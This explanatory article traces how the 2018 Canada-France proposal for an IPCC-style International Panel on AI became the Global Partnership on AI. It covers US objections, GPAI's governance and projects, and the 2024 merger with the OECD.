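# The International Panel on AI and how it became the Global Partnership on AI

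## What Canada and France proposed

In 2018, Canada and France proposed the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (IPAI) to study artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects, and to give governments a shared source of expertise. French President Emmanuel Macron presented it as an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for the world's governments since 1988. The IPAI never began work under that name. The United States objected, and Canada and France reworked the plan. A different body, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), opened in June 2020 as a forum for practical projects.

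It is hard to say how closely the original plan followed its model, the IPCC. The IPCC is unusual in that governments own it but scientists write its reports, and much depends on the rules about who does what and when.

### How the IPCC works

The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. It judges what the research shows, how certain the findings are and where they conflict. A report of this kind is usually called a scientific assessment.

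According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the chairs and vice-chairs who steer the work) nominate these experts, and the Bureau selects them. Governments, sitting together as the Panel, then use the experts' draft to decide whether the report should go ahead and to agree its scope, outline, schedule and budget. The same three groups nominate the authors, and the Bureau selects them, taking into account expertise, gender, region and the balance between richer and poorer countries.

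IPCC authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it. The authors revise it and add a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, the short digest that most officials will read. Experts and governments comment on both. They then write final drafts, and governments comment once more, on the summary alone. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers. The Sixth Assessment Report received 206,478 comments, according to *How does the IPCC review process work?* (IPCC, 2024). Fewer than 14,000 of them came in the last round, when only governments comment.

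In the well-known final step, delegates meet the report's authors and go through the summary line by line until the governments agree. The IPCC (2024) explains in *How does the IPCC approve reports?* that governments "accept" the full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating its sentences. The AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani (2025) writes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the authors attend the whole line-by-line session and can veto a change that the science does not support.

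This last step gives the findings their political weight, because a government that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later. Bommasani cites research on the "perceived binding force" of the approved summary, which means that governments that have endorsed it are not supposed to reopen its content in the UN climate talks. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the IPCC, traces how IPCC sentences and figures end up in ministers' speeches, press coverage and negotiations.

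The IPCC works slowly, with each cycle taking six to seven years, according to Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The need for agreement also lets any government delay the work. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed for the sixth time in a row to agree when the next reports should appear, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the most vocal in wanting the reports on climate impacts and on cutting emissions to come out after the UN's 2028 review of climate action. On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable again, to a meeting in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

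Requiring consensus may also weaken the content of a panel's reports. *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn (2019) for the Swiss think tank foraus, reported criticism that the IPCC's consensus rule had narrowed its picture of the climate problem and drawn attention away from weak signals of catastrophe. Bommasani makes a similar point and adds that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Anyone modeling an AI panel on the IPCC would have had to decide whether to keep the consensus rule.

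### Four texts in eleven months

The idea slightly predates the documents. Nicolas Miailhe (2018), in *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, dates Macron's proposal to March 2018, when he released France's AI strategy. Kohler and colleagues note that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, also presented climate governance and the Paris Agreement as a model for AI in 2018.

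Four texts then set out the plan. The first was the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* of 7 June 2018, in the names of Navdeep Bains, Canada's innovation minister, and Frédérique Vidal, France's research minister. The *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron* followed on 12 November at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting held that year in Paris. In December the Prime Minister of Canada published a mandate for the panel. The fourth was a draft *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, which Bains and Cédric O, France's digital minister, released on 16 May 2019.

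| Text | Who would take part | Who would choose the questions | What it would publish | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 statement | Government experts, joined by experts from science, industry and civil society | Open; a task force would advise on scope and governance | Unspecified; a way of sharing analysis and research results | The group "must be able to work independently" |
| Macron's speech, November 2018 | Top scientists, civil society and innovators, with support from the OECD and UNESCO | Not stated | Not stated | Not mentioned |
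| December 2018 mandate | Scientists, industry, civil society and governments | Members, through their requests | Reports and assessments | Not mentioned |
| May 2019 draft declaration | "Participants" who commit to ten shared values | Not stated | No reports mentioned | Not mentioned |

In June 2018 the ministers, Bains and Vidal, proposed an "international study group", not yet a panel. It would have a small permanent staff, analyse "scientific, technical and socioeconomic information" about AI and identify the consequences of its use. The IPCC describes its subject in nearly the same words, and of the four texts this one comes closest to proposing a scientific assessment. The proposal includes a clause on independence, but government experts come first in the list of members, and the other experts "join" them. In the IPCC, governments nominate authors and approve the summary, but the authors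 write the report. Bains and Vidal put officials and outside experts in one group and did not define from whom that group should be independent.

They left the details to a task force, which was to report by the end of the year on the group's scope, governance and implementation and share its results within the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes both countries. *Canada and France make historic commitment to inclusive and ethical AI* (2018), from CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that runs the country's AI strategy, gives the same plan in brief, with an invitation to other nations to join. The later texts do not mention the task force's report, so it is unclear how much of what changed afterwards came from its advice.

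Macron's speech is the only one of the four texts that mentions the IPCC. Most of it concerned the internet and his wish for a path between a "Californian" model that private companies dominate and a Chinese one that the state controls. Near the end, he promised to lead the panel project during France's G7 presidency in 2019 and gave it "a large scope". He wanted the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, to help follow the work, above all on innovation, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, to support it on ethics. He argued that there could be no genuine IPCC for AI without ethical reflection. In the same passage he also called it "absurd" that Europe made only a tenth of the world's investment in AI and urged governments and companies to invest more.

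Canada and France announced the mandate in Montreal on 6 December 2018, at a conference with about 150 participants whom the G7 partners had selected, according to the Government of Canada's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The body now had its name and a mission, "to support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". It would look at AI from six angles, including scientific advances, economic transformation, human rights and geopolitics. Possible themes included privacy, the future of work and "Acceptance and Adoption of AI". Trudeau said the body would help in "addressing some of the ethical concerns we will face", according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*.

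The mandate no longer included the June clause on independence, and a new sentence provided that the panel would produce reports and assessments "at the request of its members". Governments commission the IPCC's reports too, but they decide together, working from an outline by experts, and every cycle produces a full assessment. The mandate had no regular report, no outline stage and no rule on whether one member could make a request alone, and it did not define a member. It also did not oblige the panel to take up an awkward subject if no member asked about it.

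By May 2019, Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union were interested in the plan, according to the Government of Canada's news release *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The release describes a steering committee, a secretariat, topic-specific working groups and a yearly plenary of experts, with a launch planned for the G7 summit in Biarritz.

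The draft declaration from the same day as the mandate would commit participants to ten shared values "in their development, use and adoption of AI". Some concern how governments act at home, such as protecting the rule of law, the free market and the freedom of the press. Others concern growth, sustainable development, transparency, or closing digital divides. The draft acknowledges that these values may conflict and leaves participants to set priorities. It also provides for a review of the panel's governance within three years of launch.

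Neither the May declaration nor the news release mentions assessment reports, although the release describes the panel's structure. A pledge may not be the natural place for a publication plan, and Canada and France had not withdrawn the December mandate. But the change in wording also suggests a move away from analysis. In June 2018, analysis was the group's main task. By December, it was a means "to guide AI policy development and the responsible adoption of AI". The May declaration does not mention analysis, and the verbs it uses for participants are support, guide, facilitate, monitor and coordinate.

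### How much of the IPCC was in the plan

The proposals kept some of the IPCC model. All four texts are based on the idea that countries need shared expertise before they can act together on AI, and that no single discipline can supply it. Miailhe, who co-founded the think tank The Future Society and supported the plan, expected the IPAI to gather a large group of scientists over time and build "a solid base of facts and benchmarks". He also wanted it to improve on the IPCC by being more open to civil society and by more closely scrutinizing work outside the scientific journals, which included both sound reports on AI and fear-mongering. Eline Chivot, in *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”*, a criticism from the Center for Data Innovation, argued that such a body would only set back global cooperation.

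Both were judging a body more like the IPCC than the one the texts describe. The IPCC calls its work relevant to policy but neutral about it. The IPAI would have assessed the science, deliberated on ethics, advised on policy and encouraged adoption. Encouraging adoption fits badly with assessing the science, because a body whose mission is to support the adoption of a technology has a stake in the outcome when the evidence is unfavourable. The word "responsible" reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the mandate still treats adoption as the goal and leaves open only how it happens.

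Still, there was an argument for a broad remit. Kohler and colleagues observed that nearly everyone would prefer little or no global warming, but nobody had established what kind of long-term future with AI people want. A panel that kept strictly to evidence would have left that question to others. Macron wanted the panel to cover ethics itself. The Swiss group preferred to divide the work. Scientists nominated by governments would write regular assessments, in working groups on AI capabilities, on social impacts and on which policies work. Companies and civil society could observe and submit material but not vote on the final reports. A wider public dialogue would consider which futures are desirable.

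Their blueprint, from October 2019, shows how much an actual copy would have had to specify, though it is not a faithful copy itself. They wanted membership open to every country, a home in the United Nations, cycles shorter than five years with special reports on unexpected developments, and a qualified majority instead of consensus, so that a few countries could not block a finding. The Canadian and French texts contain no rule for approving findings. Under the May draft, a country that could not commit to the free market and a free press would have had trouble joining, whatever its scientists had to contribute, which would have kept some governments away from the evidence as well as the values.

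In August 2019, the month of the Biarritz summit, *Nature* published the editorial *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), which called for the group to be supported and protected from undue influence. The editorial described the planned body as a committee to advise on the ethics of AI, which suggests that its role in scientific assessment had become hard for scientific readers to see.

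The drafts offered the panel some support. The June statement included a small permanent staff and the May plan a secretariat, though none of the four texts specified a budget or a funder. The drafts offered much less protection from influence. After June 2018, no text protected the experts from the governments that would request their reports or gave a method for choosing those experts. Companies were a second source of pressure. The plan included industry from the start but had no requirement to declare interests, whereas IPCC authors must declare theirs at the outset. The draft declaration called for participants to foster the transparency of AI systems, but for the panel's own workings it referred to separate Terms of Reference without giving their contents.

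## How US opposition changed the plan

The United States was the only G7 member that did not express interest in the panel when G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 15 May 2019, according to the *Chair's Summary* of the meeting. Canada and France could have gone ahead without it, but they had promised to launch the panel at the leaders' summit in Biarritz that August. The G7 works by consensus, so anything the leaders announced there needed US agreement.

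The United States was also home to the leading AI companies, and a panel without the US government would probably have had less influence on what they did. The founders also had reason not to miss the Biarritz summit, because the G7 presidency rotates each year and would pass in 2020 to the United States, the only government that objected.

Talks continued despite the US refusal. In January 2020 Hans Parmar, a spokesperson for Canada's innovation department, told WIRED that the other six G7 members and several more countries were meeting every two weeks and aimed to launch in "early 2020". The six may have been less united than this suggests. Two months earlier Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice minister for innovation policy, had said that Japan was not yet taking part in the talks because the idea was "not so clear for us", according to Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans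 for global AI expert council* (2019).

### Biarritz and the new name

After the Paris meeting, the question went to the sherpas, the officials who negotiate for G7 leaders between summits. The outcome was one sentence in the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), dated 26 August. In it, the G7 leaders, including the US president, and the leaders of Australia, Chile, India and South Africa "acknowledge" Canada and France's proposed "Global Partnership on AI" and "other related initiatives". In May, the founders were still calling it the International Panel.

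Acknowledging the initiative did not commit the leaders to joining it, and the promised launch did not take place. In the next sentence of their text, the leaders welcomed the OECD's willingness to support their work on AI, in line with the OECD AI Principles. The OECD had adopted these non-binding principles for trustworthy AI in May 2019, with US support.

French officials put it more strongly. A month later, Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's AI strategy, told a parliamentary committee that Biarritz had produced an agreement to create this "GIEC de l'intelligence artificielle" (GIEC is the French acronym for the IPCC), according to the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019). He also said the body would supply independent expertise, reviving a word the founding texts had dropped after June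 2018. Malik Ghallab, a roboticist who helped plan the Partnership, was more cautious in CNRS Le Journal's *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*. He said the IPCC had inspired the project but the new body would probably work differently.

In late October, at a conference in Paris, Macron announced that the OECD would host the secretariat and that two centres of expertise, in Paris and Montreal, would support the work, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Science|Business reported that by mid-November the blueprint also had a steering committee, four expert working groups and a council that included government ministers. The United States had not joined and still opposed the idea, at least in public.

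### The American objections

US officials explained their opposition to WIRED that winter. The White House regarded the body as unnecessary bureaucracy that might slow AI development by being too cautious. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer, feared it would be "too heavy-handed" and called it "unethical to hamper and squash down the development of AI technology". She also thought it would duplicate the OECD, which already had a network of experts advising governments and principles that more than 40 countries had endorsed.

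Cédric O, the French digital minister, had raised the matter in Washington in December with Parker's superior, Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer. O told WIRED that there was "a common consensus but for one country". He said he had some sympathy for the worry about American companies, but argued that without coordination the worst uses of AI would spread, and pointed to China's use of facial recognition in its security apparatus. He said Western countries that did not want AI used in that way would need common rules. France and Canada responded to the concern about duplication by saying that the OECD would partly support the Partnership, which they had designed to complement the OECD's other work on AI.

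The body's advice would not have been binding, which is relevant to all of these objections. The body could not have made laws for its members or regulated companies.

That seems to answer the charge of heavy-handedness only in part. Parker praised the OECD AI Principles, which are also non-binding, for not being too restrictive, so she evidently thought the content of non-binding texts mattered. She had some reason to, since governments can turn advice into law at home, and a company may find it hard to ignore recommendations that all its main markets have endorsed. O himself spoke of "rules". In *The Global Forum on AI for Humanity*, the law professor Michael Geist (2019) described Macron's speech at the October conference as a vision of a global alliance on AI regulation, with repeated criticism of the big technology companies. The French government called its approach a "third way", distinct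 from those of China and the United States. According to Geist, the large American companies were almost absent from the programme, apart from two speakers with ties to Facebook and Microsoft laboratories.

The fear that the panel would stifle AI had more basis in what French politicians were saying than in the texts. The December 2018 mandate was about encouraging responsible adoption of AI.

The complaint about bureaucracy is harder to answer, because a body that cannot compel anyone has to justify its cost by what it finds out or produces, and by then the founders were no longer promising any particular report. The risk of duplication depended largely on the kind of body they created. The OECD work that Parker cited consisted of principles and policy advice rather than scientific assessment, so a panel that stayed close to the IPCC model would have overlapped with it only a little. A general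 forum on responsible AI, with an OECD secretariat, would have overlapped much more.

Chivot had made a version of the duplication argument in December 2018, when she listed a UN centre and a European Commission expert group that were already studying the effects and ethics of AI. She also doubted that the IPCC's method would work for AI. Climate science deals with an objective truth, she argued, whereas many disputes about AI concern ethics and the trade-offs that countries are willing to make. This objection is more basic than Parker's because it applies even to a panel that has no power and duplicates no other body's work. It is strongest against the ethical part of the plan, since evidence can help settle how well AI systems perform or how they affect employment. Chivot wanted the G7 to put its effort into joint research and deployment instead, and the body that opened in 2020 was closer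 to her preference than to Macron's original idea.

### Why the United States joined

The US publicly changed its position in the last week of May 2020. Kratsios explained the change in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020). He wrote that authoritarian governments were twisting AI to violate rights, and that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using it to find and punish people who criticised its handling of the pandemic. He saw the US presidency of the G7 as a chance to shape the technology around shared values. According to the South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact, citing threat from China*, he conceded that the Trump administration had generally been sceptical of multilateral agreements but said the G7 AI pact mattered as a check on China.

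O had made much the same argument months before, so China alone does not explain the timing. Kratsios gave a second reason in an Associated Press interview published in WIC News' *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). He said that after a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope, the United States had made clear that the group "would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

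The two reasons conflict. In the same interview, Kratsios complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards on facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations. A body that sets no standards can't do much about that directly, but it could offer a coalition. According to *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, the administration was motivated partly by a wish to influence how the body developed and to build a group of countries that would isolate China. Kay Mathiesen, a computer ethics scholar at Northeastern University, told the Associated Press that American companies operate everywhere and, if the United States stayed out, might have had to follow rules that the rest of the G7 wrote without them.

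The White House hosted the G7 science and technology ministers by video on 28 May. The G7 (2020) ministers declared that they intended to launch the Partnership, with an initial focus that included the response to COVID-19. The Partnership was one of several items in their declaration on the pandemic, along with data sharing, supercomputers and broadband. With this declaration the United States became the last G7 country to join, according to Inside Global Tech's *White House Hosts G7 Science and Technology Ministerial on COVID-19* (2020).

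At that meeting, ministers from only the G7 agreed to launch the Partnership, though some reports, including Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020), treated the meeting as the launch itself. The Partnership formally launched on 15 June with 15 founding members: the G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union.

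### What the founding members agreed

GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets out the terms. The members wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI" by supporting research and applied work. Experts from industry, civil society, governments and universities would carry out or assess "practical projects" in the working groups. They would meet once a year, first in Canada in December 2020. In the short term, they would also look at how AI could help with the pandemic.

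| | Founders' plan, May 2019 | Launch, June 2020 | When the change appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | International Panel on AI | Global Partnership on AI | August 2019 |
| Secretariat | Planned, with no host named | Hosted by the OECD in Paris | October 2019 |
| Working groups | On topics such as technological development and the future of work | Responsible AI; data governance; the future of work; innovation and commercialisation | November 2019 |
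| Role in policy | International coordination on AI policy development | Scientific and technical work, with policy leadership left to the OECD | May 2020, in Kratsios's account |
| Values | Ten of its own | Those of the OECD AI Principles | June 2020 |

The European Union had not yet completed its accession, and the OECD was still settling the arrangements for hosting the secretariat (OECD, 2020). Science|Business reported that Canada had committed up to C$15 million over five years, while the other 14 members had yet to disclose their contributions. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal researcher who helped pioneer deep learning, co-chaired the working group on responsible AI.

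The joint statement has no provision for regular assessments of the science or for the experts' independence. The members expected the work to strengthen "the evidence base for policy", but that was about the closest they came to the IPCC model.

### Which changes came from Washington

The evidence of US influence is strongest for the limit on policy-making, because Kratsios took credit for it at the time and the wording of the texts fits his account. In May 2019 the Government of Canada had presented the panel as a "global reference point" that would foster coordination on policy. In June 2020 the founding members credited the OECD with "international AI policy leadership" and described GPAI's own work as scientific and technical. However, Kratsios may have secured a clarification more than a retreat, since the panel was never going to issue binding rules and he spoke of making something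 clear. According to Brookings, some large European governments also insisted from the outset that policy should stay with officials who had a formal mandate to make it.

The evidence on the OECD's role is weaker. Brookings reports that the United States supported the OECD as host and suggested its principles as the foundation. Both claims fit Parker's objections. The US government had already endorsed the OECD AI Principles, so it could join without accepting any new values, whereas the ten values in the draft declaration included some it had not endorsed. But Macron had wanted the OECD involved since 2018, and Brookings adds that Canada and France welcomed the legal and administrative convenience of an OECD host, although they had envisioned an independent institution under their own leadership. US pressure probably strengthened the case for an OECD host, which the founders had other reasons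 to choose. The evidence that the United States influenced the choice of principles is stronger, though it still comes mainly from one account written four years later.

According to the same Brookings commentary, the name changed because the United States joined and the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. That order of events can't be right, because the new name was in the Biarritz text nine months before the United States joined. WIRED also reported the name on 6 January 2020, when the US government was still refusing to join. The commentary gets other dates wrong too, placing Canada's G7 presidency in 2017 and France's in 2018, when they were in 2018 and 2019.

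The motive could still be correct. The name changed between mid-May and late August 2019, while the sherpas were negotiating a text that the US president would have to accept. American negotiators may have asked for a title that sounded less like the IPCC in return for allowing a mention. If so, the change helped to get the Partnership into the Biarritz text and did not follow from US membership. Another possible explanation is that the founders had stopped talking about assessment reports by May 2019, and "partnership" better described what they were planning. Pailhès's remark in September suggests that the French government, at least, did not want to drop the comparison with the IPCC.

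The working group on innovation and commercialisation is hard to attribute to the United States, although it would have suited the Trump administration. It was in the French and Canadian blueprint by November 2019, and the founding texts had promoted innovation from the start. The White House complained about the plan's bureaucracy, but by the launch the plan had gained a ministerial council and two centres of expertise, and the United States joined anyway.

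The founders had removed the assessment reports from their public plans three months before Biarritz. American officials may have objected to the reports in private, but Parker and Kratsios complained to reporters about regulation, bureaucracy and overlap with the OECD. A panel that only assessed the science would have given them less reason to complain about regulation and overlap.

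## How the Global Partnership worked and what was lost

Ministers had final authority in GPAI from the start, but in the early years outside experts held real power one level below them. According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), a Council of ministers or their deputies set the direction and decided which countries could join. A Steering Committee with five government and six non-government seats drew up work plans and set up the working groups. All the experts formed the Multistakeholder Experts Group, which met at least once a year, at GPAI's annual summit.

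That group brought together 100 to 150 people from science, industry, civil society, trade unions, international organisations and governments. They served as unpaid individuals for six to eight hours a month, or about two working weeks a year, and had to find funding for their own travel. In 2021, GPAI accepted people who had nominated themselves for the first time, taking 15 alongside the government nominees.

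Officials and experts had separate support staff. The OECD secretariat in Paris worked for the Council and the Steering Committee, while two centres of expertise worked for the experts. The Montreal centre, a non-profit called CEIMIA, supported two of the four working groups, those on responsible AI and data governance. A centre at Inria, France's national institute for digital science, supported the other two, on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation. Canada and France each paid for their own centre.

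Governments later made more of the decisions themselves. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which the Council approved in Tokyo that November, gave governments and experts six seats each on the Steering Committee. An Executive Council of officials from every member met three times a year and now approved projects, appointed experts, and created or closed working groups.

### One project from proposal to report

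Under the 2022 terms, each working group proposed projects once a year. The Steering Committee turned the proposals into a work plan, which the Executive Council approved. The working group then chose at least three experts to lead each project. These leads had to send drafts to both bodies for comment, but the leads, rather than any government, approved the final text. The working group's experts took sole responsibility for it. The full expert group reviewed the result before it went to the ministers, whose role was to welcome and discuss it.

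A project on social media shows how much such a report could achieve. It began in GPAI's first round of projects in 2020 and was still running in 2024, according to GPAI's *Social Media Governance project*. Alistair Knott, Dino Pedreschi and Kate Hannah led it, working with two New Zealand universities. They sought methods governments could use to study the effects of recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees next. According to GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report*, the project built on the Christchurch Call, a commitment by governments and technology companies to remove terrorist and violent extremist content, and used New Zealand as its first case.

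The team proposed a fact-finding study inside the companies, focused on terrorist and violent extremist content. They argued that it would reveal what the recommender systems were doing without compromising users' rights or the companies' intellectual property. They presented the idea at the 2021 summit, then spent a year talking to companies about a pilot. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) describes that effort and follows the proposal through the year's debates on regulation.

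GPAI could not make any of this happen. The companies held the data and could refuse. Member governments could legislate, but they had no duty to respond to the report. GPAI's copy carries a disclaimer that the opinions in it are those of the experts and not necessarily those of GPAI or its members. According to CEIMIA's *Governance and Human Rights*, the team later planned to work with EU bodies on the audit and transparency requirements of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The EU is a member of GPAI, but its power over the companies comes from its own law.

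### Why GPAI struggled

The most detailed account of what went wrong is the September 2024 Brookings commentary by Andrew Wyckoff. For more than a decade, he led the OECD's directorate for science, technology and innovation, which hosted GPAI, according to his Brookings profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*. He retired in July 2023, according to the OECD's *Andrew Wyckoff*, the same year GPAI's members were renegotiating the secretariat's place at the OECD.

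So Wyckoff knew the partnership from the inside, and he was defending its merger with his former employer. He does not favour centralisation in general, as he co-wrote *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which argued against consolidating global AI governance. The other evidence is not neutral either. The fullest record of GPAI's results comes from the Montreal centre, which had to justify its own funding, and neither Canada nor France appears to have published an evaluation.

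Wyckoff's main complaint about GPAI's structure is that Canada and France organised all the substantive work through their centres. Other members felt little ownership, and the OECD and other bodies working on AI had no clear way to contribute. The rules do not quite support this, since the 2022 terms limited the centres to operational and administrative help and let a single member block a centre's plan to bring significant outside money or support into a project. The OECD also had a standing invitation to every working group.

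The centres organised the experts' meetings, ran the election of their chair and handled most project money, so Canada and France probably had more influence than the rules suggest. Other members seem to have wanted to share this role. The 2022 terms let them support projects through their own national AI institutes, and in December 2023 they appointed a third centre, in Tokyo, to work on generative AI.

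The commentary's claims about money are better supported. To attract members, GPAI let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. According to Wyckoff, the resulting uncertainty led to high staff turnover and made GPAI lose its early momentum. By 2022 members were supposed to pay equal shares towards the secretariat, but the payments were still voluntary. The share was €54,000 by 2024, which would have raised about €1.6 million a year if all 29 members had paid. Wyckoff thinks a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

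He also writes that it is "nearly impossible" for foreign governments to fund another government's centre, but the Montreal centre did get such funding. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) lists C$5.4 million from the United Kingdom for work on data justice, data trusts and an energy database, and C$1.5 million from Singapore for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies. CEIMIA's non-profit status may have made this easier. But the grants paid for particular projects that interested the two donors, so they did little for the stability of GPAI as a whole.

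Wyckoff considers the confusion over GPAI's mission the most fundamental problem. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy, while governments wanted practical tools. He writes that the experts grew frustrated and GPAI produced few useful results.

GPAI's own terms support his point about the confusion. They direct it to concentrate on applying AI "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". But under the same terms, projects are also meant to inform members' policy-making, and one sentence describes GPAI as assessing information on AI's impacts. Like the June 2018 statement, that sentence borrows the IPCC's wording, including "options for adaptation and mitigation", which suits climate change better than AI. An expert who read it could reasonably have expected to join something like the IPCC.

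### What GPAI achieved

It is harder to judge whether the results were useful. By March 2024 CEIMIA had counted 50 deliverables from 28 projects. A year later the total was 87, and more than 60 organisations had tested or adopted the centre's results, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d’activités* (2025). These figures combine GPAI projects with the centre's own, leave out the Paris centre, and do not separate organisations that tried a tool from those that kept using it.

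Some of the work was practical. CEIMIA worked with the Centre for AI and Climate to develop Weave, an open data platform, using more than £1.2 million from the British government. Weave holds electricity readings from over two million British homes, and people in more than 40 countries have downloaded data from it. It is useful, but far from an assessment of how AI is affecting the world.

Wyckoff judges the Global Partnership's usefulness against what the OECD produced in the same years, including a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and work on tracking AI incidents. His own directorate was responsible for much of that, but the comparison still has some merit because governments and regulators need common definitions more often than pilot projects.

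He gives GPAI most credit for its diplomacy. Membership grew from 15 to 29, with newcomers including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. This was a real gain for a project that began inside the G7, at a time when international cooperation was getting harder. The choice to keep expectations about money low probably helped bring countries in, but it also left GPAI short of funds.

### The merger with the OECD

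Wyckoff describes the merger as a remedy for these failures, but it was also a response to a deadline. According to the concept note for the merger (GPAI, 2024), the OECD's agreement to host the secretariat was due to end in December 2023, and talks on a new one failed that year. Members obtained a six-month extension. A working group, initially of 18 members, then offered a choice between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and creating a joint partnership with the OECD under GPAI's name.

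In March 2024 the Executive Council chose the joint partnership. It approved the final terms on 26 June and gave ministers two days to object in writing, with silence counting as approval. The hosting arrangement expired on 30 June. The OECD (2024) announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

The joint partnership had 44 member countries, plus the European Union. They were the OECD's members and six others: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All six already belonged to GPAI, so all the new members were OECD countries.

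Three bodies now run GPAI. The Council of ministers gives general direction. The Plenary, in which every member has an equal place, meets twice a year and approves the work programme, new members and publications. A Steering Group prepares the Plenary's decisions but does not make any itself. The old expert group merged with the OECD's expert network into a community of more than 500 people. Most of the secretariat's money comes from the OECD's core budget, and members outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year. The three centres still depend on their own countries for funding.

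This made GPAI cheaper and steadier, as Wyckoff expected, but the experts lost influence. In 2021 they and other non-government members held six of the eleven seats on a decision-making committee. Since the merger, their representatives have been able to speak in the Plenary but not to take part in its decisions. They have also lost control of most reports. The OECD secretariat now drafts GPAI's documents in consultation with experts. The Plenary approves them by consensus, so one government can hold up a report, whereas the old Council could decide by a two-thirds majority.

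Experts and centres can still publish their own work under a related brand, outside GPAI's programme and budget, after members have had three weeks to comment. CEIMIA has concentrated on this kind of work since the merger, and in May 2026 it announced a workshop in Montreal on tools for governing AI, the *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (CEIMIA, 2026).

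GPAI's Council met in New Delhi again on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit, with ministers from Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. It welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia, bringing the membership to 46 countries and the EU. The United States is still a member, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. New members must adhere to the OECD AI Principles and show that they promote responsible AI "grounded in human rights". The 2019 draft declaration included a commitment to a free press, so Saudi Arabia would probably not have signed it.

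According to GPAI (2026), the ministers' priorities included tracking national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, analysis of AI agents, a policy toolkit, and a voluntary scheme in which AI companies report on their own conduct. These could all inform governments, but none is a regular scientific assessment.

### GPAI, the plan and the IPCC compared

The French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* is a draft fact sheet that probably dates from around May 2019, since it refers to the panel's declaration. It provides for a yearly meeting of experts "to produce report" and for further reports on subjects such as privacy and the future of work. The founders had therefore not given up on reports as completely as their public declaration and news release that month suggest.

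| | IPCC | Plan for the IPAI, 2018–19 | GPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Assess climate research without prescribing policy | Share expertise and guide the responsible adoption of AI | Put principles for responsible AI into practice |
| Authorship | Scientists whom the Bureau selects from nominations | Experts from several sectors, with no method of selection | Working-group experts until 2024; since then mainly the OECD secretariat, with expert advice |
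| Choice of questions | Governments together, from an outline by experts | Members, through their requests | Governments, from experts' proposals until 2024; since then the Plenary, with input from experts |
| Government approval | Line by line for the summary; acceptance of the full report | No procedure, but countries would "commit to consider and advance" the conclusions | None for expert reports until 2024; since then consensus on anything under GPAI's name |
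| Output | A full assessment every six to seven years | A yearly expert report and reports on particular issues | Project reports, tools and data; until 2024, also a yearly expert report |
| Funding | Voluntary contributions, mainly from governments | Not specified | Voluntary shares until 2024; since then mainly the OECD budget. Countries fund their own centres |

The largest loss was a regular, independent assessment that governments had committed to receive. The founders never set out all of its parts in one document. The June 2018 statement promised independence, and the draft fact sheet described a yearly report and a commitment to consider its conclusions.

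GPAI did keep a yearly report, which under the 2022 terms was to bring together the working groups' results and give an overview of developments in AI. But summarising one organisation's projects is a much smaller task than reviewing everyone's research, and ministers only had to "welcome" and discuss the report. A commitment to consider the findings would have given the experts grounds to ask what a government had done about them, even though it would not have bound any government to act.

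The IPCC combines expert authorship with government endorsement, while GPAI has had the two at different times. Before 2024, GPAI's experts could publish without government approval, which gave them more freedom than IPCC authors have over their summary, but no government had to endorse the result. Governments now endorse GPAI's reports, but the experts no longer write most of them.
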